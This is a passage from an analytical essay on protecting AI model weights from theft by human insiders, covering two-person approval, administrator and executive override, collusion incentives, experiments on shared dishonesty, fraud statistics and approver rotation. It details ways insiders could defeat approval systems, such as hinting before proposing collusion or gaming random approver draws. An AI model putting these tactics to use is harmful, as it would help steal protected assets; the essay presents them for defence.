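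The Commonwealth Fraud Prevention Centre's *Segregation of duties* recommends that Australian government bodies confirm that nobody can bypass the separation "even when pressure or coercion is applied". However, this conflicts with the need for emergency access. A developer that must be able to move its weights within an hour, perhaps because a data center is on fire, cannot protect against coercion by delaying every copy by two days. It could exempt only copies to a few destinations it already controls.

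### People the rule does not bind

All of this assumes that the person who wants the weights needs someone else to approve the request. Someone with two people's credentials can file the request from one account and approve it from the other. The security company Sophos alleges that Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA) in 2013, tricked colleagues into giving him their credentials. If so, the agency's computers would have recorded his actions as those of several people. Hardware keys make credentials harder to borrow, but an employee can still lend a key to a colleague.

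Administrators are the larger problem because whoever maintains the copying service may be able to turn off its approval check, create a second account or read the weights directly from storage. If four administrators can do this and each has a 1% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least one is corrupt is 3.9%. That is nearly 400 times the chance that an independent requester and approver are both corrupt, and a stricter approval rule would not reduce the risk from administrators.

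The NSA confronted this problem after Snowden's leaks with Secure-the-Net, a program of 40 measures, including two-person access control for data centers and machine rooms. In June 2015 it told Congress that it had completed 34 of them. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) examined seven of the measures at four sites. The auditors found that the NSA had carried out two effectively and two partially, and had not effectively carried out the other three.

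Two-person access was one of the partial successes. At three of the four sites, the auditors found unlocked server racks inside the protected rooms, and the agency had no guidance on managing keys. A two-person rule at the door provides much less protection if either person can open a rack while the other isn't looking. The agency had also not extended its stricter sign-in procedure to all high-risk users.

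The NSA did not know how many people had privileged access, meaning more access than ordinary work requires. It had tracked the number manually in a spreadsheet that it no longer had. After the leaks, it removed some users' privileges, made them reapply, and reported that it had reduced the number. But according to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General, the number then rose steadily, as did the number of data transfer agents, the people allowed to move data on or off NSA systems with removable media. An AI developer would make a similar mistake if it guarded its copying service while more and more employees could export data by other routes.

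The auditors did not choose the four sites as a statistical sample, so their findings cannot give a failure rate for the whole agency, and an unlocked rack does not mean that somebody misused it. The NSA agreed with all the recommendations but defended its progress, saying it had greatly reduced its risks in a short time and that no single measure could remove them. Even so, a well-funded agency with an urgent reason to act still had gaps in its two-person rule three years after the leaks. The auditors blamed the NSA's lack of a strategy for measuring whether each step was complete. Their recommendations included regularly comparing the number of privileged users with the number the agency's work required.

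Executives may be able to get around the rule without any technical access. When managers set aside a control that binds everyone else, auditors call it management override. An executive can order an approver to consent or an administrator to make an exception, and either may obey because they assume the order is legitimate or fear for their job. Zhao and colleagues mention a milder version in hospitals, where junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's preparation. Sometimes a company openly grants an executive the power to bypass the rule, as in Shamir's example of the president who can sign alone.

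The Commonwealth Fraud Prevention Centre advises limiting and monitoring any access that lets people override a system's controls. This works better for administrators than for executives, who may manage the people doing the monitoring. An approver can more easily refuse an executive if the approver reports to a different manager and if someone outside the executive's control, such as a board committee, receives a record of every exception. The company could also require two people to turn off the approval check.

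### What rotation and vetting could change

Rotation and random assignment could make coercion considerably harder if approvers are chosen unpredictably. The Northern Bank gang knew by Sunday night whom it needed on Monday. If the bank had drawn two keyholders at random from a group of 20 on Monday afternoon, a gang holding the families of two people in that group would have had a 1 in 190 chance of having the right pair. This protection disappears if the gang learns the names long before the approval, since it can then target those people. Vetting can reveal debts or secrets that expose an employee to blackmail, but an employer cannot screen out people because they have families.

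Rotating approvers could either reduce or worsen the problem of inattention. An approver who rarely works with the engineer is less likely to approve out of habit, but also knows less about the project and may be unable to spot a false reason. In the 2026 trial, only experienced nurses benefited from working in pairs, which is a reason to avoid rotating in people who are new to the work. Vetting for honesty would not identify approvers who are overworked or bored.

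Neither rotating approvers nor vetting them would have done much against the Bybit deception, because any signer, however trustworthy, would have opened the same altered page. The signers needed a reliable view of what they were signing.

Rotating approvers also does nothing to stop an administrator who can act without approval. Vetting administrators is worth more than vetting approvers, because an administrator can reach the weights without a second person. Halving p from 1% to 0.5% lowers the chance of a corrupt administrator among four from 3.9% to 2.0%, while the risk from an independent pair falls only from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 40,000. But even the lower figure for administrators is about 200 times the pair's original risk, so a developer would gain far more by removing administrators' ability to act alone than by vetting them.

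## How do insiders come to collude, and how often does it happen?

An engineer who can neither deceive the approver nor get around the approval rule needs the approver's help. Even if both are corrupt, they have to discover each other, agree on terms and keep the secret. This is much easier for people who already know each other well.

### What makes collusion difficult?

Corrupt employees don't identify themselves, so the engineer has to ask an approver to collude and risk being reported. Suppose the engineer expects to make $1 million from the theft, considers being reported as bad as losing $2 million, and loses nothing if the approver refuses but stays silent. Asking is then worthwhile only if the approver is more than twice as likely to agree as to report the approach. On average, the engineer would lose $990,000 by asking a near-stranger with a 1% chance of agreeing and a 50% chance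 of reporting, but gain $260,000 by asking a close friend with a 30% chance of agreeing and a 2% chance of reporting.

Insiders can lower the risk of approaching a colleague by hinting first. An engineer might complain about pay, joke about how much the weights would sell for, or ask the approver, as a favor, to sign a harmless request without reading it, and stop if the approver reacts badly. An approver who thinks only an explicit proposal is worth reporting may have nothing to report until the engineer is already fairly sure the approver will agree.

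If the approver is willing to collude, the two must agree on how to divide the money. Neither can act without the other, so each can demand most of it, and a quarrel over shares can end the plan. An equal split is a natural compromise, but it may seem unfair to an engineer who found the buyer.

They also have to trust each other afterwards, since neither can sue a partner who fails to pay. Stolen weights require more trust than stolen cash, because a partner can secretly keep a copy and sell it again. Either partner might also confess years later, out of guilt or in exchange for a lighter sentence. But each can ruin the other by talking, which gives both a reason to stay silent.

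### Recruitment through family and friends

Anthony Black, a guard at the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow Airport, helped a gang rob it in November 1983. One of the robbers, Brian Robinson, was living with Black's sister. As Pedersen recounts, Black had given the gang a key to the front door, information about the alarm system and the identities of the two guards who each knew part of the vault combination. The robbers threatened those two guards, Black pretended to be a victim, and the gang left with three tons of gold.

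Robinson therefore did not need to search for a corrupt guard or sound out strangers. But the family tie also helped the police soon connect the two men. Black confessed and gave evidence against Robinson, who was sentenced to 25 years.

Black could not have opened the vault himself, and the two guards who could were honest. The split combination failed because Black told the gang which guards to coerce. A developer therefore has a reason to keep its list of approvers confidential.

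The spy ring run by John Walker, a US Navy warrant officer, depended even more on personal ties. Walker began selling the keys to Navy cipher machines to the Soviet Union in the late 1960s. After he retired in 1976, he relied on other people with access to keep up the supply. He first recruited Jerry Whitworth, a friend and fellow Navy communications specialist. He later recruited his brother Arthur, who worked for a defense contractor, and his son Michael, a sailor.

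Walker also tried to recruit his daughter Laura, who was in the Army. She refused but did not turn him in at the time. His wife Barbara had learned of the spying early on but kept quiet for years, until she went to the FBI in 1984, after their divorce. Agents arrested Walker the following May.

The ring is evidence about recruitment but not about dual authorization, because each member stole material he could reach by himself. It suggests that the risk of being reported is far lower within a family than the 50% assumed above for a near-stranger. But the ring and the Brink's-Mat gang are famous because they were caught, and investigators naturally look at a suspect's relatives. Conspiracies between people with no visible connection are probably harder to detect, so conspirators may be family or friends less often than known cases suggest.

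### When is a bribe worth taking?

Economists have studied collusion mainly as a deal between a worker and the person who checks the work. The standard model, which Jean Tirole published in 1986, has an owner, a supervisor and an agent who does the work. The agent knows things about the work that the owner can't see, such as how easy it was. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence of these things, and can hide it but can't fake it. If the evidence would cost the agent money, the agent may pay the supervisor to hide it.

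The owner can prevent this side deal by paying the supervisor at least as much for the evidence as the agent would pay to hide it. That makes supervision more expensive even if nobody offers a bribe. The owner can also reduce what the agent stands to gain from hiding the evidence, which lowers the bribe the agent can afford.

This applies to dual authorization, with the approver as the supervisor and a false request as the evidence. Suppose the engineer would make $200,000 from the theft, the company has a 10% chance of finding out, and each partner regards being caught as a loss of $500,000. Each then has an expected loss of $50,000. The approver will accept any bribe above $50,000, and the engineer can afford to pay up to $150,000, so they can agree on any amount in between.

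If the company rewards any approver who reports a corrupt request, an approver who takes the bribe gives up that reward, so the lowest bribe they would accept rises by the same amount. A $100,000 reward closes the gap.

| Situation | Lowest bribe the approver accepts | Highest bribe the engineer can pay | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | $50,000 | $150,000 | Yes |
| $60,000 reward | $110,000 | $150,000 | Yes |
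| $120,000 reward | $170,000 | $150,000 | No |
| No reward, 28% chance of discovery | $140,000 | $60,000 | No |
| $120,000 reward, theft worth $20 million | $170,000 | $19.95 million | Yes |

A smaller reward is enough if bribes are hard to pay in secret. If each dollar is worth only 60 cents to the approver, who has to launder the money or spend it discreetly, the engineer's best offer of $150,000 is worth $90,000 to the approver. Any reward above $40,000 then beats that offer.

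The last row shows why rewards are a weak protection for model weights. If the weights are worth $20 million to the thieves, the company would have to offer nearly as much to outbid them. A reward that large would also encourage fraud, because an engineer and an approver could stage an attempted theft, have the approver report it and split the reward. Tirole excludes this possibility by assuming that evidence cannot be faked, but real employees can easily fabricate a corrupt request. A modest reward is still useful for showing that the company wants reports, but a very large bribe would pay more.

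A company can also make partners less sure of each other. Margarita Leib, who studies ethical decision-making at Tilburg University, suggests policies that forgive people for their own part in wrongdoing if they come forward. Suppose such a promise leads each partner to expect a 20% chance that the other will confess. Together with the 10% chance of discovery by other means, this raises the chance of exposure to 28%. As the table shows, the deal is then no longer worthwhile for a $200,000 theft, even without a reward.

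People who expect to be forgiven may be more willing to collude. A developer could limit this by offering full forgiveness only to those who come forward before anyone copies the model weights.

An approver can also take payment for not checking requests. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) extend Tirole's model to a supervisor whom the agent pays in advance to stop monitoring. They find that the owner can ignore this kind of deal when supervision is likely to produce information at low cost. In dual authorization, an approver paid not to read requests would leave the same record as the nurses who skip double-checks because they are busy. Approvers have less excuse for not checking if the approval system makes checking quick.

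These calculations assume that everyone would steal for enough money. Many people would refuse any bribe, but experiments suggest that a person's honesty also depends on whether they act alone or with a partner.

### Experiments on people who lie together

Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, tested whether people lie more readily in pairs. They put 280 people in Germany into pairs, and each pair played 20 rounds of a die game. In each round, the first player rolled a die in private and reported the result. The second player saw this report, then rolled another die in private and reported a number too. If the two reports matched, each player received that number in euros. Otherwise, neither received anything.

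The 20 pairs who played under these rules reported an average of 16.3 matches in 20 rounds, while honest pairs would average about 3.3. First players lied too, since the rolls they reported averaged 5.02, when honest rolls would average 3.5.

Another 36 people played both roles themselves, and reported 11 matches. Other pairs played with different payments for one of the players. The table gives the results when the payment to the second player changed. The last column is a rough estimate of how often the second player reported a non-matching roll as a match, assuming every match beyond the expected one in six was a lie.

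| Payment to the second player | Average matches in 20 rounds | Estimated share of non-matching rolls misreported |
|---|---|---|
| The matching number in euros, same as the first player | 16.3 | 78% |
| €6 for any match | 15.3 | 72% |
| €1 for any match | 12.2 | 53% |
| €1 whether or not the reports match | 8.3 | 30% |
| One person plays both roles | 11.0 | 46% |

The row with a guaranteed €1 most resembles an approver on a fixed salary, who earns the same whether or not the request is genuine. Removing the second player's stake cut the lying considerably. Even though only their partner gained, these players still reported more than twice as many matches as honest players would. So an employer can't assume that an approver with nothing to gain will always refuse.

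Changing the first player's payment had almost the same effect as changing the second player's, even though the second player decided whether the reports matched. The second players evidently cared how much their partners earned. In dual authorization, a requester's motives can therefore affect an approver who has no motive of their own.

Players also influenced each other without speaking. Weisel and Shalvi called a first player "brazen" if they reported a six in all 20 rounds, and a second player brazen if they reported a match in all 20. Under the equal-payment rules, all five second players with a brazen partner were brazen too, compared with five of the other fifteen. The correlation between partners was about 0.58, far above the 0.1 used in the probability model. In another pair, the first player kept reporting fours, and the two matched for five rounds. When the first player reported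 another four, the second reported a six, apparently to suggest that they switch to a more profitable number. The pair lost one round's pay, and an observer could not have proved that the six was a signal.

Over the past decade, some research on dishonesty has failed to replicate or been retracted over alleged data fraud. This result has held up better. Weisel and Shalvi repeated the equal-payment and guaranteed-payment versions in the United Kingdom and found similar levels of lying. Doubling the payments made no difference. Adding £2 to every payment, so that players earned something even when their reports differed, seemed to reduce lying in the equal-payment version, though the difference could be due to chance.

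The die game removes almost every obstacle to collusion. The players knew that nobody could catch them, the experimenters had assigned them a partner, the rules fixed how to divide the money, and the only loss was to a research budget. The results therefore indicate how willing people are to join a partner in a small lie when cooperation is safe and easy, but an employer can't use them to estimate how many people would help steal something valuable.

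Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborative Dishonesty*, combined the results of 34 papers on the subject, with 10,923 participants and 87,771 decisions. Participants lied more when their partners lied, and lying increased as a task went on. Groups lied more when financial incentives were high and when no third party was harmed. The effect of incentives doesn't necessarily contradict Weisel and Shalvi's finding that doubling the payments made no difference, because a comparison across many experiments can detect an effect that a single doubling is too small to produce.

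The result on third parties is more encouraging for dual authorization. People who approve the theft of a model's weights can hardly believe that it harms nobody, although they may tell themselves that a rich company will survive the loss. Leib concludes that managers should make the harm from lying more prominent. She also suggests that they could refuse to tolerate even small deceptions, because dishonesty spreads within a group. A small deception might be signing a colleague's request unread and recording it as checked. Punishing this harshly could discourage approvers from admitting mistakes, so a zero-tolerance rule would have to be combined with the forgiveness she recommends for people who come forward.

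Leib and colleagues also found more lying in laboratory studies than in field studies, and in groups with more men or younger members. A developer should not use the last two findings to select approvers, because they are averages from games and choosing staff by sex or age would be illegal in many countries.

The 34 papers used 21 different tasks, but 78% of the decisions came from versions of Weisel and Shalvi's die game, so the findings on partners' influence rest largely on this one design. A few of the other tasks resemble an approval system more closely. In one, the first player earns money by claiming to have rolled a target number, and the second player checks whether the claim is true. Before the check, the first player can offer a bribe, which is a share of the money that the second player receives only by approving the claim. The experimenters guarantee this payment, whereas a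 corrupt engineer and approver would have to trust each other.

### Laboratory tests of the four-eyes principle

Europeans often call dual authorization the four-eyes principle. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested it in a standard bribery game, in which one player can pay another for a favor at the expense of others. Introducing the principle increased corrupt behavior, and Schikora doubted that it should be recommended in general.

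This is the opposite of what the probability model predicts for independent people, but a small change to the model can explain it. Let p be the chance that an official is willing to take a bribe. If two officials have to agree, and they discuss the offer first, a willing official may win over an unwilling one. Call the chance of this w. Then

P(the pair takes the bribe) = p² + 2p(1 − p)w.

Adding a second official makes corruption more common whenever the willing official wins more than half of the arguments (w), whatever share of officials is willing (p). If 30% of officials are willing, pairs who never influence each other accept 9% of bribes. If the willing official wins half the arguments, pairs accept 30%, the same as an official acting alone. If the willing official wins 70% of them, pairs accept about 38%.

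The formula contains a 2 because either official can favor the bribe. If only the engineer could propose a theft, the 2 would disappear, and adding an approver could never make the risk greater than p. But an outside buyer can contact either person, and a corrupt approver can persuade an honest engineer to file a request. A developer therefore has reason to make the approver decide before discussing the request with the engineer, and to record any attempt to change the decision.

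In *Do two bribe less than one?*, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) had two people play the briber instead of the official. This made no difference when they played the game once, but they paid fewer bribes when they repeated it. By contrast, lying increased over time in the experiments that Leib and colleagues reviewed. The tasks are too different to settle which result would apply to colleagues who approve each other's requests every week.

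*The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four Eyes Principle*, by Horten, counts three experiments on the principle. Two found that it increased corruption, and one found that it reduced it. These results are enough to reject the idea that a second person's conscience reliably prevents corruption, but too few to conclude that adding a second person usually makes it worse. Much of the value of dual authorization probably comes from obstacles that these experiments leave out, especially the risk that an honest colleague will report the offer.

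### How many frauds involve more than one person?

Case records reflect those obstacles, because real offenders had to overcome them. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, surveys its members every two years. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 frauds by people against the organizations they worked for, in 143 countries and territories. The investigations took place between January 2024 and September 2025.

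People acting alone committed 51% of the frauds, pairs committed 18%, and groups of three or more committed 31%. Losses rose steeply with the number of people involved.

| Number of perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss | A quarter of cases lost at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 | $250,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 | $580,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | $1.6 million |

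ACFE suggests that groups cause larger losses partly because they can bypass controls together. Larger frauds may also need more people to carry out. The median loss for a pair works out to $62,500 per person, only slightly more than the $55,000 for someone acting alone. This comparison is rough, because a loss to the employer is not the same as a gain to the thief. Still, a partner adds risk for little extra money, so it would make sense for pairs to form mainly when one person can't commit the fraud alone.

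Only some of the 49% of frauds with more than one perpetrator involved two insiders. Other employees made up 48% of the accomplices, vendors 29% and customers 11%. If a second employee was involved in the same share of these cases, that is roughly a quarter of all frauds. The other frauds with accomplices are closer to Brink's-Mat, where an insider helped people outside the company. An outside accomplice can't give the second approval under dual authorization, but can pay an insider to give it.

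ACFE's method probably makes collusion look more common than it is. It asked each investigator to describe only the largest fraud they had worked on during the period, and groups commit larger frauds. Most had handled more than five cases in the previous two years, so they usually had several to choose from. The survey also leaves out undiscovered frauds and cases where the investigator was not reasonably sure who was responsible. These omissions could hide collusion if partners cover for each other well, and investigators may also identify one offender and miss the rest.

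The figures also vary widely by region and industry. Collusion appeared in about a third of cases in the United States and Canada, but was much more common in Sub-Saharan Africa and Southern Asia. Among technology companies worldwide, the share was 54%. Some of this variation may reflect which frauds companies investigate, as well as how often employees collude.

Researchers in Carnegie Mellon University's CERT program, working with the US Secret Service, reached a different result in 2012. They studied 80 frauds in the US financial sector, 67 of them by insiders, and found that most did not involve collusion. When an insider did have a partner, it was generally someone outside the organization. The cases came from law enforcement, so they exclude frauds that companies dealt with privately. That could be a large omission, because 46% of the victims in ACFE's survey did not refer the case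 to the authorities. In both this study and ACFE's, many accomplices were not employees.

We can't estimate the probability that a given requester and approver will collude from either study, because we would need to know how many pairs had the opportunity and did nothing. The share of frauds that involve collusion can also rise when a control works well. Suppose a company has 100 thefts a year, 10 of which involve collusion. If dual authorization prevents all 90 thefts by people acting alone and none of the others, the share involving collusion rises from 10% to 100% while the number of thefts falls from 100 to 10.

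ACFE's data support the idea that conspirators have reason to fear being reported. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common detection method, and more than half of the tips came from employees. But the typical fraud had lasted 12 months when the victim discovered it. To prevent the theft of model weights, a tip has to arrive before anyone copies them, whereas a tip in the sixth month of an embezzlement can still save half the money.

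## How is rotation supposed to prevent collusion?

Employers use rotation to stop conspiracies from forming or to break them up, without relying on somebody to notice and report them in time. NIST suggests rotation for dual authorization but doesn't explain how it would help. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) says in its guidance on insiders at nuclear sites that the two-person rule is effective only while neither person becomes complacent, and that long friendship can make people complacent. It therefore advises managers to rotate the members of each two-person team whenever possible.

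### Four ways to change who approves

Rotation can mean several things. Under scheduled rotation, people take turns in the job, so a company with ten qualified approvers might put two on duty in January and another two in February. Re-pairing changes who works with whom but leaves the same people in the job. Random assignment picks a new approver for every request. Mandatory leave requires people to take time off while somebody else does their work.

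The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996) recommends that banks require employees in sensitive jobs, such as trading and wire transfers, to stay away from their duties for at least two weeks in a row. During that time, the bank has to block the employee's remote access, and colleagues must not carry out the employee's instructions. Most importantly, someone else must do the absent employee's daily work, because this exposes unusual activity.

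### Trust, uncertainty and discovery

Frequent changes of partner leave less time to build trust. In the earlier example, an engineer who asked a near-stranger to collude lost money on average, while one who asked a close friend gained. Rotation should keep more colleagues near-strangers to each other.

Rotation also reduces how much two corrupt partners can expect to gain from each other in the future. Stapenhurst and Clausen (2026), in *Turning Bribes into Lemons*, note that a small reward for honesty may not outweigh the long-term benefit of being known as someone who accepts corrupt deals. They suggest assigning auditors at random so that the same people rarely meet again. Suppose an engineer pays an approver $1,000 a week to wave through careless requests, and the company offers $20,000 for reporting this. An approver who handles the engineer's requests every week for a year would collect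 $52,000 by keeping quiet. If the system instead picks one of nine approvers at random each week, the same person can expect about $5,800, which is less than the reward for reporting.

However, rotation introduces a corrupt employee to more people. If a company with ten approvers draws a new pair every week, each person is on duty for about ten weeks a year and works with about six different colleagues. Each colleague is a possible accomplice but might also report being approached.

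Requesters find it harder to recruit an accomplice in advance when they don't know who will approve the request. A requester who has recruited three of nine possible approvers has only a one in three chance that a random draw will pick one of them, and has already risked being reported at least three times. The requester could instead wait for the draw and then try to bribe whoever is picked, which leaves less time for persuasion but requires only one accomplice.

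The reason for mandatory leave is different. According to the Federal Reserve, most frauds and embezzlements require the wrongdoer's continual presence. A clerk who steals one customer's deposit may have to keep covering the gap with money from later customers. A stand-in who keeps the books honestly for two weeks is likely to discover that money is missing.

A theft of model weights may need no such upkeep, because the thieves can go on leave once the copy has left the company. The IAEA distinguishes this kind of abrupt theft from protracted theft, in which an insider takes small quantities until they add up. Leave and rotation work much better against protracted theft, although they may also expose preparations for abrupt theft, such as test transfers or an unexplained account.

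A developer can slow thieves down by limiting how fast data can leave. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues includes a physical limit on the bandwidth out of the systems that hold the most sensitive weights. Larger transfers must go on encrypted physical media, so anyone who got a false approval for such a transfer could still steal everything at once.

### Bribing someone whose price is unknown

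A requester who knows which approver to bribe may still not know how much to offer. Ortner and Chassang (2017), in *Making Corruption Harder*, studied how an employer could use this uncertainty. As in Tirole's model, a monitor can hide evidence for a bribe, here from a criminal. The employer detects some false reports and fires the monitors responsible. A monitor therefore accepts a bribe only if it exceeds the wage they would lose multiplied by the chance of detection. If every monitor earns the same wage and faces the same scrutiny, the criminal can work out exactly what to pay.

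Suppose an engineer under dual authorization would gain $100,000 from a false request but lose $100,000 if the approver reported it. If the company treats all approvers alike, it must give each of them an expected loss of $100,000 for consenting to deter the engineer. It could instead do this for a randomly chosen half and give the others nothing to lose, without telling the engineer who is in which half.

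The engineer can no longer profit from offering a bribe. Any approver would accept $100,000, but that would use up the whole gain. A token bribe works half the time, so the engineer gains $100,000 in half of cases and loses $100,000 in the rest, for an average of zero. The company gets the same deterrence at half the cost.

It can save even more by varying how much approvers have to lose. Under Ortner and Chassang's formula for the cheapest arrangement, half of them have nothing to lose and the rest have amounts spread between zero and $100,000. The average is about $31,000, a saving of 69%.

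Like rewards for reporting, secret incentives help little when the theft is very valuable. If the engineer would gain $20 million and lose $500,000 when reported, then by the same formula, secret incentives save only about 9%, and approvers would still need to have an average of about $18 million to lose.

Paying people different amounts for the same work may also seem unfair, so Ortner and Chassang suggest varying scrutiny instead. A developer could recheck some approvers' decisions often and others' rarely, and keep the list secret. Ortner and Chassang compare this to Operation Ampscam in New York City, in which police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them. A contractor who knew about such operations could no longer assume a small bribe was safe.

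This only works if approvers can't prove to a requester how closely the company watches them. Rotation could help keep this secret, because a requester who works with the same approver for years may learn which decisions the company rechecks.

Randomness can also backfire when approvers already differ in how strongly they object to taking bribes. Suppose that 5% of approvers would accept a particular bribe under ordinary scrutiny, none would under heavy scrutiny, and 30% would under light scrutiny. Watching half of them heavily and half lightly raises the share who would accept from 5% to 15%. If the figures were instead 40% under ordinary scrutiny, 10% under heavy and 50% under light, the same change would lower the share from 40% to 30%.

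Ortner and Chassang show that random incentives make crime worse if, across the whole range of bribes a criminal might pay, weak objections are rare and stronger ones increasingly common. This may well describe people a developer has carefully chosen for their honesty, and if so, the developer should watch all of them equally. Random incentives work better under the opposite pattern, in which weak objections are the most common.

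Stapenhurst and Clausen also criticize the scheme because it breaks down if people who obey the rules sometimes look guilty. Such a person will always find it worthwhile to offer at least a small bribe. Their alternative resembles poker. In their example, a property developer would make £10 million from a hotel if an auditor hid evidence against it. Offering the auditor £10.1 million for the evidence would prevent a bribe, but would be very expensive.

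The regulator gives the auditor and the developer each a secret random number between 0 and 1. If the auditor reports the evidence, whoever has the higher number wins £10.1 million, but only if that number is at least twice the other person's. Half the time nobody wins, so the average cost is £5.05 million.

Now suppose the two consider splitting the hotel's profit equally. Someone with a very high number does better by refusing and playing for the prize. Anyone still willing to split therefore probably has a lower number, which gives people with slightly lower numbers a reason to refuse too. This continues until nobody agrees to the split. The full scheme adds another random number to defeat more elaborate deals.

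Few companies would want to use this to protect model weights, since it could pay an engineer millions after a failed theft. Like Tirole's model, it assumes that nobody can easily fake evidence. It is relevant to rotation mainly because it is weak against people who meet repeatedly, a problem Stapenhurst and Clausen would address through random assignment.

### When rotation helps conspirators

Rotation can make it harder to recruit an accomplice, but it can also help approvers who have already agreed to collude. Suppose that two of a company's ten approvers have agreed to steal the weights, and that the two approvers on duty can together authorize a copy. Ten people form 45 possible pairs, so if the company draws one pair at random and keeps it for the year, the chance of picking the two colluders is 1/45, or 2.2%.

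If the company draws a fresh pair every week, the colluders get 52 chances. The probability that they are on duty together at least once is

1 − (44/45)^52 ≈ 69%.

| How often the company draws a new pair | Chance that the colluders are on duty together within a year |
|---|---|
| Once a year | 2.2% |
| Every quarter | 8.6% |
| Every month | 24% |
| Every week | 69% |
| Every working day (250 a year) | 99.6% |

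In every row, the colluders spend an expected 2.2% of the year together. A permanent pair is unlikely to be corrupt, but if it is, it stays corrupt all year. Weekly draws make it likely that the colluders will be paired at some point, but only for a short time.

For a continuing fraud, this is usually an improvement. If colluders can steal $10,000 in each week they work together and nobody discovers them, the average loss is about $11,600 a year whether pairs are permanent or change weekly. But a permanent corrupt pair would take $520,000 a year, whereas a corrupt weekly pair usually has to hand over to honest people after one week. If those successors notice the theft, the average loss also falls.

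Two colluders need only one week together for a single theft of model weights, and weekly re-pairing makes that theft 31 times as likely. If they wait, they have an even chance of being paired within 31 weeks. Rotating through all 45 pairs in turn is even worse, because it guarantees them a week together and they may know the date in advance.

A limit on outgoing data could change the result by slowing the theft. If stealing the weights took ten weeks of false approvals, a permanent corrupt pair could still do it, but under weekly draws the colluders would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting ten weeks together within a year.

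The value of re-pairing against a single theft therefore depends on whether colluders are already in the pool or turn corrupt during a long partnership. Weekly draws raise the risk from two existing colluders by about 67 percentage points, but they may keep an honest pair from becoming corrupt. Even if they always do, they reduce the overall risk only when the chance that a permanent pair turns corrupt within the year is more than about two-thirds of the chance that the pool already contains two colluders. An employer is unlikely to know either probability.

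### How to draw an approver

Random assignment avoids some of this difficulty because a colluder has to make a request before the system chooses the approver. If the system draws from the other nine people, the chance of getting the accomplice is 1/9, or 11%. This is five times the chance of drawing a corrupt pair in any one week, but each failed attempt shows a false request to an honest person.

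How much protection this gives depends on whether honest approvers report the requests they refuse. If they never do, ten attempts give the colluders a 69% chance of success, the same as a year of weekly re-pairing. If each honest approver has a 50% chance of reporting the request, and one report ends the scheme, the colluders succeed only 20% of the time, even with unlimited attempts. If the chance of a report is 10%, they succeed 56% of the time.

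A developer should therefore have staff routinely report suspicious requests, and have somebody outside the team investigate them. The IAEA advises nuclear sites to review access requests whether or not anyone approved them, and to investigate attempts to defeat the two-person rule. Investigators also need to see repeated minor refusals, since a requester may be testing how approvers react.

The system must fix the contents of a request before it draws the approver. Otherwise, an engineer could file a harmless request every week and change the destination only when the accomplice was drawn. Honest approvers would never see anything suspicious, and the engineer would have a 99.8% chance of getting the accomplice at least once in a year.

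Requesters must not be able to choose an approver or get a new one by canceling. An engineer who can see the approver's name, withdraw the request and submit it again will need nine attempts on average to reach the accomplice. To prevent this, the system can send a resubmitted request to the same approver and record every withdrawal. It can also hide the approver's name until the decision, although the requester and approver then have to discuss any questions through the system.

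An engineer can also improve the odds of getting an accomplice as approver by choosing when to file a request. If only two approvers are available at three in the morning and one is the accomplice, random assignment gives the engineer a 50% chance. A company can hold ordinary requests until enough approvers are at work, and check whether anyone tends to file requests when few people are around.

Whoever controls the draw can defeat all of these measures by picking an accomplice as the approver. Stapenhurst and Clausen acknowledge the same problem in their own scheme, which assumes that nobody can bribe the "casino" dealing the numbers, instead of assuming that nobody can bribe an auditor. They suggest that a cryptographic protocol might replace the casino. For a simple draw among approvers, it may be enough for two separate teams to each supply part of the random number and to let auditors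 check the result.

Reports are also hard to interpret after a company changes its rules. Ortner and Chassang show that a fall in reported crime may mean only that more monitors are accepting bribes. They propose comparing monitors who already have different incentives but face the same criminals. If those under closer scrutiny report more crime, making the policy slightly more like theirs should reduce crime. A police force could collect enough reports for this, but an AI developer with two or three suspicious requests a year could not.

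### What rotation costs

Rotation needs a reasonably large pool of approvers. With only three, there are three possible pairs, so two colluders have a 98% chance of being on duty together at least once in ten weekly draws. If requests are assigned at random instead, a colluder's request has a 50% chance of going to the accomplice. Mandatory leave makes collusion even easier, because only the colluders remain when the honest approver goes away for two weeks.

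Adding approvers helps only if they are trustworthy. If the pool grows from 10 to 20 and contains two colluders, the chance that one draws the other as approver falls from 11% to 5%. But if the ten new people include two more colluders and all four cooperate, the chance of drawing an accomplice rises to 16%. A larger pool is also more likely to include someone corrupt.

The IAEA recommends rotation but also tells operators to keep the number of people with access to the minimum necessary. An AI developer can ease this conflict by letting approvers consent to access without being able to open or copy the weights themselves. Nuclear sites are less able to do this because the IAEA wants both people in a two-person team to have an unobstructed view of the material and of each other.

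The draft by Thiergart and colleagues also narrows the pool, by requiring at least one person with the highest of five clearance levels to take part in any operation on the weights. If only three of a developer's ten approvers have this clearance, a requester without it must get consent from one of those three. If one of the three is an accomplice, that person will be selected one time in three instead of one in ten.

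Rotation can also reduce expertise. If a company receives 50 requests a month, two permanent approvers who share the work see 25 each, while ten see five each and learn more slowly what a normal request looks like. Approvers also have to be qualified, which limits who can join the rotation. A developer could keep one approver who knows the project and draw a second from outside the team, but then three people have to agree to every copy.

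Random assignment is hardest to maintain in emergencies. If each approver has a 60% chance of answering a call within ten minutes at night, a request to one randomly chosen approver has a 40% chance of waiting longer than that. Calling everyone and accepting the first answer would nearly always be faster, but it would let an accomplice wait by the phone and answer first.

A safer compromise is to draw three names in a fixed order and call the next person only if the previous one doesn't answer. If all three are honest, this reaches somebody within half an hour about 94% of the time. If one of the nine approvers is an accomplice who always answers, it raises the chance of reaching them from 11% to about 17%. The company also has to check afterwards that the emergency was real, because a corrupt engineer could otherwise invent one to get the extra draws.

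## Does rotation work in practice?

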